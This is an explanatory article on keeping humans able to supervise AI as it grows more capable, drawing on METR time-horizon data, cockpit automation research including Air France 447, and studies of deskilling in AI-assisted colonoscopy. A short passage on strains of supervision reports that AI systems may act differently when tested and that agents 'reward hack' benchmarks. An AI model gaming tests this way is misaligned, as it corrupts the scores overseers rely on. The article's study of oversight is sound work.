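# How humans can keep supervising AI systems as their capabilities grow

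## What it means to supervise an AI system, and why capability makes it harder

Supervising an artificial intelligence (AI) system means watching what it does and being able to correct it. Doctors supervise software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, drivers supervise cars that keep their own lane, and programmers supervise programs that write other programs. Laws and company rules rely heavily on this supervision. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee any system it classes as high-risk. Supervision gets harder because the systems improve from month to month while the people who watch them do not. More and more of the work also goes to agents, which are AI systems that take many steps and use tools to reach a goal, with little human direction between steps. An agent may make hundreds of changes while its overseer, the person assigned to supervise it, is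 still reading the first few.

The two broad responses are to limit what AI systems can do, through technical means or rules, and to make people better at supervising them, through training, practice, better tools and better-designed work. Most organisations combine the two, and the main disagreement is over which to rely on when the other fails.

### Oversight, control and constraint

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "supervision" to cover both control and oversight, two terms that regulators and engineers often use interchangeably. They define control as the power to start, limit, change or stop what a system does, either before it runs or while it is running. An engineer exercises control, for example, by denying a program permission to delete files. Oversight is monitoring and judging what the system does, with or without intervening. An auditor who reads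 last month's logs is exercising oversight and may discover that the program deleted a customer's records, but the audit can't restore them.

The confusion matters because someone who can watch a system cannot necessarily stop it. Suppose a hospital appoints a doctor to review a diagnostic tool's results but gives her no authority to suspend it. The hospital can truthfully report that it has human oversight, but its patients are no safer. Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight meant to prevent harm needs some control behind it. A stop button is also useless to someone who cannot tell when something has gone wrong, and on their account the ability to detect failures is the only thing that every form of oversight requires.

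A constraint is a limit on a system that people set from outside. Technical constraints include permissions, isolation from the internet and automatic checks. Policy constraints include laws, pauses, and danger thresholds at which a company has promised to hold a model back. Manheim and Homewood would classify the technical kind as control and the policy kind as governance, but one word for both is convenient because either kind holds or fails whether or not a person is watching at the time.

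When a person does monitor an AI system, they usually do it in one of two ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve a decision or action before it takes effect. For example, an email assistant drafts a reply but does not send it until the user presses "send". With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene, as when a driver uses cruise control and keeps a foot near the brake. Hospitals combine the second arrangement with constraints when they use infusion pumps, which deliver a drug within preset limits on dose and flow while staff monitor the patient.

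Having a person in the loop or on the loop does not guarantee effective supervision. Manheim and Homewood describe people in the loop whose job is to approve what a computer has in effect already decided, in a process not designed to respect their judgement. People on the loop miscommunicate, or stop noticing alarms that sound too often. A company that claims to have a human in the loop therefore still has to show that this person can catch the errors that matter.

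### Five strains

Growing capability strains supervision in five separate ways. They are worth keeping apart, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

An AI system can produce more than anyone can read. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an OpenAI model had graded 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every one, and found this both ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about checking a selection, such as borderline cases or the kinds of answer where the system was weak. The study involved four small groups and explored how the work felt, so it cannot show how many errors people miss at that pace. But it suggests that past a certain volume, the overseer's skill lies in choosing what to check.

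Speed is a separate problem, because an overseer can be too slow to supervise even a single action. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injection in a running engine, which works too quickly for a driver to supervise, so engineers set its limits in advance. More generally, they argue that real-time supervision fails whenever harm occurs before a person can understand what is happening and react. Understanding usually takes longer than reacting, so a more prominent stop button helps little.

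Supervision is also harder when the work lies beyond the overseer's expertise. Manheim and Homewood describe a language model that changes the code of a complex system. Automatic tests can catch some faults, but a person watching the changes learns little, because even the system's developers often do not know what a given change will do. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares human and AI scores on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Human experts answer roughly 65% correctly, while GPT-4 scored 39% in late 2023 and the leading model of 2026 scores about 94%. The article concedes that the comparison is imperfect, and answering exam questions is not the same as supervising. Still, experts who get a third of the answers wrong are badly placed to grade a model that gets nearly all of them right. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant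 to let people judge work that is too hard for them to judge unaided.

Errors can also become too rare to hold a supervisor's attention. The World Economic Forum article describes a hypothetical radiologist whose software is nearly always right, and who by the hundredth scan has drifted from evaluating the image to confirming the software's reading. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong and to miss what it fails to flag. In classic flight-simulator studies cited in the article, professional pilots made such errors around 55% of the time, even though the information that would have exposed the fault was in front of them. A related problem is approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless, stop attending to any of them. One would expect it wherever a coding agent asks its user to confirm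 each command. Both problems get worse as systems improve, because mistakes become rarer.

Last, an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, recognised laboratory tests and cut emissions while they lasted. Volkswagen's engineers programmed that behaviour deliberately, but an AI system may learn something similar in training if training rewards whatever satisfies the examiner. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, keeps a running record called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which describes a routine precaution against a milder form of the problem. After each round of tests, software and human reviewers search the runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent has collected the score without doing the task as intended, and the reviewers correct the results. Any reward hacks they miss remain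 in the scores that overseers rely on.

### The pace

METR also publishes the best-known measure of how quickly the pressure is growing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to do it. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success for every task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon therefore measures how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long the agent works by itself. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

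The journalist Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon Marcus put at 16 hours in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. METR noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. By November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, put the doubling time at four months.

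The time-horizon estimates are uncertain, especially for the most capable models. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could establish an upper bound. Estimates for less capable models look more reliable. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, the new values generally fell within the old intervals. The choice of a 50% success threshold matters more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, but 27 minutes at 80%. Marcus objects that a graph based on 50% success does not address reliability at all. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and the sample of human testers is small and biased.

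In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had released on their own staff's use of AI. He calculated that the systems succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates derived from benchmarks are more than thirty times higher, even though he had adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, and that its human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project.

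This criticism is less reassuring for supervision than it seems, because if agents are less dependable on real tasks than on benchmarks, the overseer has more errors to catch. A twelve-hour horizon means that an agent fails about half the time on tasks that would take a person a day and a half of work. Someone has to find out which attempts failed, and checking by redoing the work would take the day and a half that the agent saved.

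*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found models weaker where success depends on judgement than where a computer can check the answer. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. So for now, people still have to decide what is worth testing.

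### Two strategies

The case for constraints starts from the limits of human attention, which no training can bring up to machine speed. Manheim and Homewood accept that constraints fixed in advance can be harder to guarantee than human review of each output, but argue that they are sometimes the only workable option because the system is too fast or review is too expensive. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, in a 2025 paper that Manheim and Homewood cite, go furthest and argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. On this view, having a tired person approve a stream of requests can be worse than having no reviewer, because it lets everyone else believe that someone is in charge.

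The argument holds only if people can specify the right limits. As Manheim and Homewood say, a programmed limit is enough without further oversight only where its designers have formally described the systems involved and the situations in which it must hold. Engineers can do that for a fuel pump, but they can't, or can't yet, do it for an agent with a web browser and a company's passwords. When the agent's circumstances change, a limit that was right last month may no longer cover everything it should.

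People are needed because someone who understands the work has to set the limits, test them and repair them. The World Economic Forum article argues most forcefully that overseers stay competent through practice, and that the AI system has taken over that practice. Better systems can therefore weaken oversight. This is called deskilling, the fading of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in use. Lisanne Bainbridge described the same trap in industrial automation in 1983. The article proposes that organisations make overseers demonstrate that they can override a system, and that professionals regularly work without AI, as pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot. These proposals are meant to preserve what might be called verification capacity, people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated check.

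The article supports its claim about deskilling mainly with reasoning and imagined cases, such as a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and becomes worse at noticing when a clause is missing. Its benchmark figures show that machines have overtaken experts, not that experts have become worse. Supporting the claim would require measuring people's skills before and after they start relying on AI.

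Both camps agree that an inattentive or ignorant reviewer catches little, but they disagree about how much that can change. Manheim and Homewood argue that a further review helps when reviewers miss an error because they are fallible, but not when they lack the understanding to find that type of error. Shorter shifts, second readers and better alarms will therefore help a lot if growing capability mainly produces tired overseers. If it mainly produces overseers who lack the necessary understanding, organisations must either teach them faster than the systems improve or narrow what the systems may do.

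### What effective oversight requires

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as effective if it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. This is a stricter test than whether an overseer exists, and oversight can meet it to different degrees. At the least, people take over when the system fails. A more demanding standard is that they find its errors while it appears to be working. The most demanding is that person and system together do better than either would alone, which requires the person to correct wrong outputs and leave correct ones alone.

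They sort the conditions into three groups: people, technology and organisations. Overseers need relevant knowledge, skill and motivation. The technology needs to be reliable and to show its state through warnings, measures of uncertainty and usable displays. The organisation must supply time and resources and assign responsibilities. In their example, software analyses head scans for bleeding, a radiologist reviews what it flags, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer tracks the software's performance over months. Each can see something the others cannot. For example, the radiologist may correct one report without learning that the software's performance has been declining for months.

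According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring can fail at three points: the information may not reach the overseer in time, she may not notice it, or she may misread it. To intervene, she must also have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a helpful action must be available without unacceptable drawbacks. A nurse may monitor well and correctly suspect a faulty recommendation, but if she must wait an hour for permission to ignore it, the patient can still get the wrong dose. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, whose work Gaube and colleagues build on, add a requirement that designers easily forget: overseers must be in control of themselves, neither exhausted nor drunk.

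Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions often fail. People are bad at watching passively for long periods, explanations of an AI system's output do not reliably produce understanding, and productivity targets may reward staff for accepting results quickly. For systems of many interacting agents, real-time oversight may be infeasible, and they suggest that such systems may also need containment before deployment. Human oversight and constraints on AI systems therefore depend on each other. Where the conditions are missing, the overseer can become a scapegoat, held responsible for harm they had no means to prevent.

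Evidence is needed to tell which of these difficulties training or design can resolve and which call for tighter limits. That evidence comes from settings as different as cockpits, clinics, classrooms and AI companies. Comparing them requires asking the same questions about each: what people supervised, what limits the system had, what the people had to do, what researchers or operators found when they measured the result, and what changed as the system improved.

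## Airline cockpits and reactor control rooms: practice required by rule

Airlines and nuclear power stations have the longest record of people supervising capable automation. Pilots and reactor operators are both on the loop: two pilots watch the autopilot fly the aircraft for most of a long flight, and reactor operators also spend much of their time watching automation. Regulators in both industries require recent practice as well as a licence, because someone who passed a test years ago may no longer be able to do the machine's work by hand.

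### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why this happens. It deals mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge, a psychologist, starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

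Taking over from automation requires manual skill. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshoot and then overcorrect. The skill fades without use, so experienced operators who have spent years watching the automation may perform like beginners when they have to take over. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so they need more skill than routine work requires.

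Taking over control also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves. People recall such knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they acquire it by trying things and seeing what happens. They retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. An operator must also know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but someone who has to act on a sudden alarm has no time to do this.

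Watching is hardly easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If engineers installed the computer because it makes decisions faster and takes more factors into account than a person can, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, a task Bainbridge calls impossible.

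Her main remedy is practice. Operators could run the process by hand briefly in every shift or, "if this suggestion is laughable", train on a simulator. They cannot rehearse a fault that nobody has foreseen, so the training should teach general problem-solving. She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. Where a failure leaves only seconds to react, she would rely on an automatic response. If engineers cannot build a reliable one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the plant. She notes the irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

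The paper makes an argument supported by earlier studies and does not measure how fast people lose skills or how much practice would preserve them. Still, its argument has fit accidents well for decades.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the last minutes from the flight recorders. The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet on autopilot, with a second system, the autothrust, controlling the engines. The captain had left to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in charge.

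An A330 calculates its airspeed from air pressure, which it measures with three heated tubes called Pitot probes. The flight-control computers normally use the middle of the three readings. If one reading differs too much from the others, they discard it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree, the computers discard them and change how they translate the pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft. They also make this change if the measured airspeed falls by more than 30 knots within one second. At 2:10 a.m. ice crystals probably blocked the probes. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot and then the autothrust disconnected.

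The aircraft also lost all its protections except the limit on the load on the airframe. In normal operation the computers also limit how steeply the pilots can pitch or bank, and prevent them from flying too fast or stalling. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the oncoming air at too large an angle, called the angle of attack. The display no longer showed the highest and lowest safe speeds, and the only unambiguous sign in the cockpit of an approaching stall was a spoken warning. The stick now worked the roll controls directly, so the pilot had to correct every roll himself, while control of the nose felt much as before. In a conventional aircraft a pilot has to pull back on the controls to reach a stall, which helps him recognize it, but in this mode the A330 could stall without any such pull.

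The crew's manual task was quite simple on paper. They had to keep the wings level, hold a suitable pitch and engine thrust, recognise that the speeds were unreliable, and follow the procedure for that fault. The probes recovered quickly, and none of the three speed displays was wrong for much longer than a minute.

The co-pilot at the controls made large corrections to stop the aircraft rolling while pulling the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. His colleague called out that they had lost the speed readings and asked him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose, but not enough. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could keep flying. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned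 to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

The cockpit displays and warnings made the problem harder to diagnose than it needed to be. The screens showed consequences, such as the loss of the autothrust and of the protections, but no message stated that the computers had rejected the airspeeds. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to steer, vanished and reappeared several times. At one point the bars indicated that the nose should go up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. After that, lowering the nose could restart the warning, so the right action seemed to bring the danger back.

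Bainbridge's account fits the accident closely, except that she describes skills that fade, whereas BEA found that the co-pilots had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. They had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but they knew the scenario in advance and did not get the many messages they later faced. They had practised stalls only at around 10,000 feet, and knew that a stall was coming. The two men look more like Bainbridge's later generation, who never acquired the skill because the automation was already doing the work.

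This crew was not unusually weak, either. In the earlier cases of lost airspeed that BEA studied, crews never carried out the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all who heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant. Because those flights had not strayed far from their paths, Airbus, Air France and the regulators concentrated on better probes and assumed that the written procedure covered the remaining risk, even though crews were not following it.

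After the accident, Air France replaced the probes, and in the summer of 2009 it added a simulator session on unreliable airspeed that included high-altitude flight without the normal protections. BEA asked the European regulator to require regular practice in recovering from stalls by hand and to build surprise into training. It also asked for reviews of the flight director and of the 60-knot cut-off in the stall warning. The accident report shows that two licensed pilots with some 9,500 flying hours between them could be unprepared for a basic task. But an accident report cannot show how a better-trained crew would have coped, and it leaves out the flights on which automation prevented a human error.

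### Which skills fade

Simulator studies better show how common the weakness is and which skills it affects. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew with the automation on, then by hand, and also by hand using only raw instrument data. The researchers recorded how often the pilots made operationally significant errors, including large deviations in speed, altitude or course.

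The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. A pilot has to build and update a mental picture of where the aircraft is, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

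This result is worrying for supervision because an overseer needs that picture to notice that something is wrong. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these cognitive skills if they stay actively engaged in supervising the automation. If so, how pilots watch would matter as much as how often they fly by hand. The evidence for this is only suggestive because the study had 16 pilots. It also compared different skills in the same pilots, without measuring how good those skills were before years of automated flying.

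*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) is less reassuring about manual control. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand from raw instrument data. Recent flight practice predicted their performance more strongly than total flying experience or time since flight school, according to the summary in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026).

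The two studies can be reconciled because they measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted significant errors, whereas Haslbeck and Hörmann looked at fine motor control. Bainbridge had predicted that fine adjustments of force and timing would suffer most from disuse. A pilot may control the aircraft acceptably and still have lost precision. An earlier paper, *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), is consistent with this. It tested 57 Airbus pilots with very different levels of practice and training on a 45-minute approach and landing, and found that the difference had a significant effect.

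These studies are observational, so pilots with more recent practice may also have differed in other ways. Haslbeck and Hörmann still considered the evidence strong enough to recommend that long-haul crews, who make only a few flights a month, receive training in manual skills or switch more often between long-haul and short-haul flying.

Asking pilots whether they need such training is unlikely to help. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, which published the study, the pilots believed they had kept a high level of skill, but their performance on every manoeuvre fell below the standard for a US airline transport pilot's certificate.

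### What the rules require

American regulators therefore set minimums that do not depend on anyone's confidence. Gan and Gan cite the 2026 text of the federal rules for both professions:

| | Reactor operator | Airline pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter | Three take-offs and three landings in the aircraft type |
| Period | Calendar quarter | Preceding 90 days |
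| If the person falls short | 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming | May not serve as a pilot |

The reactor rule amounts to 56 or 60 hours at the controls every three months. An operator could spend all those hours watching a plant that runs perfectly, so the rules also require an annual operating test and annual practice of specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. This is close to what Bainbridge recommended, which was ordinary work to keep operators familiar with the plant and simulated faults to practice the skills that ordinary work doesn't use.

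The take-off and landing rule covers much less of the job. The American rule did not apply to the pilots of Air France 447, but their records show how little such a count can reveal. Each had made at least five take-offs and six landings in the previous three months. In that time, the co-pilot at the controls had flown 191 hours and made eight take-offs and seven landings. He was in good practice by that count, but none of those flights had taught him to fly by hand at 35,000 feet.

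In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, cited an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to include manual flying in both training and ordinary flights, because continuous use of automation does not reinforce the skill. A government and industry working group made a similar recommendation later that year. Both were advice, whereas pilots must meet the minimum of three take-offs and landings to work.

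In 2016 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General examined the FAA's response to the problem. According to Gan and Gan, he found that the agency's procedures did not ensure that pilots who had learned to supervise automation could still fly well by hand. The FAA had asked for more practice, but it was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Its procedures may have changed since.

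Inspections are a weak substitute for such measurements. BEA found that the French aviation authority carried out about 80 inspections a year at Air France, which operated some 350,000 flights. Crews generally knew what the inspectors expected and behaved accordingly. The airline complied with the rules and inspectors found no major deviations, but an internal Air France safety report described the flying skills of some long-haul and newly trained pilots as poor.

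Gan and Gan propose a better test that measures verification capacity directly and checks whether it will last until help or new training takes effect. An hours requirement can support this, but someone has to establish how many hours are enough. The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap because it requires competent overseers but doesn't specify how they are to stay competent.

### How far the lesson carries

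The aviation and nuclear rules depend on knowing who the overseers are. Pilots and reactor operators are few and licensed, and their employers keep records of their work, so a regulator can take someone off duty for missing a quarter's shifts. People who supervise AI agents usually need no licence, and they include programmers and office workers who would not describe themselves as overseers. An employer could still set practice requirements for its staff, but it would first have to decide which of them supervise something dangerous enough to justify the cost.

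Aircraft and reactors also change far more slowly than AI models. The A330 that crashed had entered service in 2005, and pilots who already flew a related Airbus needed to learn only the differences. An AI company can replace a model within months, and nobody can give overseers a complete list of what has changed. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, as METR's recent figures suggest, it grows by about two-thirds in the 90 days within which an airline pilot must make three landings. Practice on the old model may teach people to look for errors that the new one no longer makes.

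Aviation's most useful advantage over AI oversight may be that its automation often alerts pilots when it stops. The crew of Air France 447 misunderstood their situation, but they knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected. When a language model makes an error, it usually continues in the same confident prose. Skill at taking over is of little use to overseers who don't know when it is needed, so they need practice in finding hidden errors at least as much as in doing the work themselves.

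In other respects, AI is easier to supervise. People can often stop an agent that is writing a report or changing a test copy of some software, whereas a crew cannot pause an aircraft in flight to read the manual. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and notes that people are impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. An organisation can give its overseers that time by limiting agents to actions that people can interrupt and undo. This advantage disappears when an agent controls something that cannot safely stop, or acts faster than anyone can interrupt it.

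Practice also preserves only skills that people already have. Pilots flew by hand before there were autopilots, so a regulator can define good manual flying and test for it. No such standard exists for work that no human expert can do or judge unaided, and more practice would not create one. But much of what AI has taken over so far is work that people did competently by themselves a few years ago, such as reviewing code or finding growths in a patient's bowel, and they can lose those skills through disuse in much the same way as pilots.

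## Colonoscopy with AI detection: a fall in unaided performance

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Removing them prevents the disease. Hospitals judge the work by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers, but in one large trial about a quarter of the doctors fell short of the recommended rate.

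An AI detection aid analyses the video during the examination and marks suspicious spots on the screen, but doesn't steer the instrument or remove anything. The doctor decides whether each mark is a real growth and must also search the rest of the bowel lining, because the aid misses some growths and cannot mark what the camera never shows. Finding growths the aid missed takes the same skill as working without it, and hospitals can measure that skill by switching the aid off and counting the growths doctors find.

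### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection aid in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the aid was on. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the aid arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the aid. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

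Before the AI aid arrived, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when the aid was off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but its size is very uncertain. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

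On days when the aid was on, the detection rate was 25.3%, higher than on the other days but no better than the doctors' rate before they had the aid.

The study does not show that patients were harmed. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy stayed the same, and the doctors found six cancers in the earlier period and eight in the later one. The fall in the detection rate also varied among doctors and centres. The rate for the five women dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could explain. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results in one period tend to be followed by results closer to average.

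### Other explanations for the fall

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the aid, so other changes that winter could have caused the fall. The biggest known change was in workload. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors may have had less time or been more tired.

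Workload could explain the whole pattern. If overwork lowered detection every day and the AI aid recovered about three percentage points when it was on, the rates would match those observed. Data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel would have helped to test this, but the researchers had none.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The doctors did 648 colonoscopies without the aid in the second period, not many fewer than the 795 in the first, so they were hardly out of practice, which supports his view. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on an aid are less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI. A doctor who kept that habit when working without the aid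 would find fewer adenomas even if their skill had not faded.

It matters which explanation is right, because lost skill and lost attention need different remedies. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in a published response to the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, that doctors naturally practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, and that this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors would need without the tool. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off, much as regulators require recent practice from pilots. But the Polish doctors already worked regularly with the AI off, and they found less on those days, so practice without the AI may do little unless someone also measures what the doctors miss.

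In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### Later studies have not found the same fall

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, is the closest follow-up to the Polish one. The two studies share an author, Yuichi Mori. The Norwegian study followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI aid, then with one, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel lining, including adenomas) of 5 millimetres or more.

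| | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved significantly while they used the aid, and no other change was significant. Neither group did significantly worse after losing the aid than before getting it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using the aid on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, the harm might be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the aid. That would be reassuring about permanent loss of skill, but less reassuring for a hospital that uses AI every day and whose system suddenly fails, because its doctors would be in much the same position as the Polish ones.

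The Norwegian result is weaker evidence against deskilling than it first appears. The experienced doctors found no more with the aid than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which lasted two years or more for some of them, and ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

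The two studies' margins of error also overlap. Both report odds ratios, where 1 means no change and anything below 1 means fewer detections. The Polish estimate was 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89), and the estimate for the experienced Norwegian doctors was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A modest fall would be consistent with both, although the studies measured slightly different things.

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), also found no decline in unaided detection. It used three years of records from one centre that had installed an aid in half of its endoscopy units, and measured detection in the other half. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which makes this result hard to interpret as well. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for evidence that clinicians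 lose skills after using AI and found direct evidence only in the Polish study.

### What the aid adds while it is on

Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Two other studies found less benefit. A randomised trial with 914 patients in German private practices, summarised by ReachMD, found no significant improvement. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers 17,604 colonoscopies and reports a rate of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without. The extra adenomas were mostly tiny, and doctors did not find advanced adenomas more often with AI.

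The Polish result also suggests that many trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. They compare colonoscopies with and without AI by doctors who do both, and using AI may make those doctors worse without it. In Poland, AI appeared to raise the detection rate by about three percentage points when the researchers compared colonoscopies with and without it in the same period, but it showed no gain over the doctors' earlier performance.

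A large American study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), largely avoids this problem because it randomised whole facilities of the Veterans Health Administration. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that 42 facilities received the detection aid and 97 served as controls. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that detection rates rose by 4 points at the facilities that adopted the aid and fell slightly at the others. Doctors at the control sites had no aid to become dependent on, so their dependence cannot explain the gain.

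Researchers do not yet know whether more detection means fewer deaths. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that long-term studies are lacking and that doctors using AI remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, whose removal does not prevent cancer.

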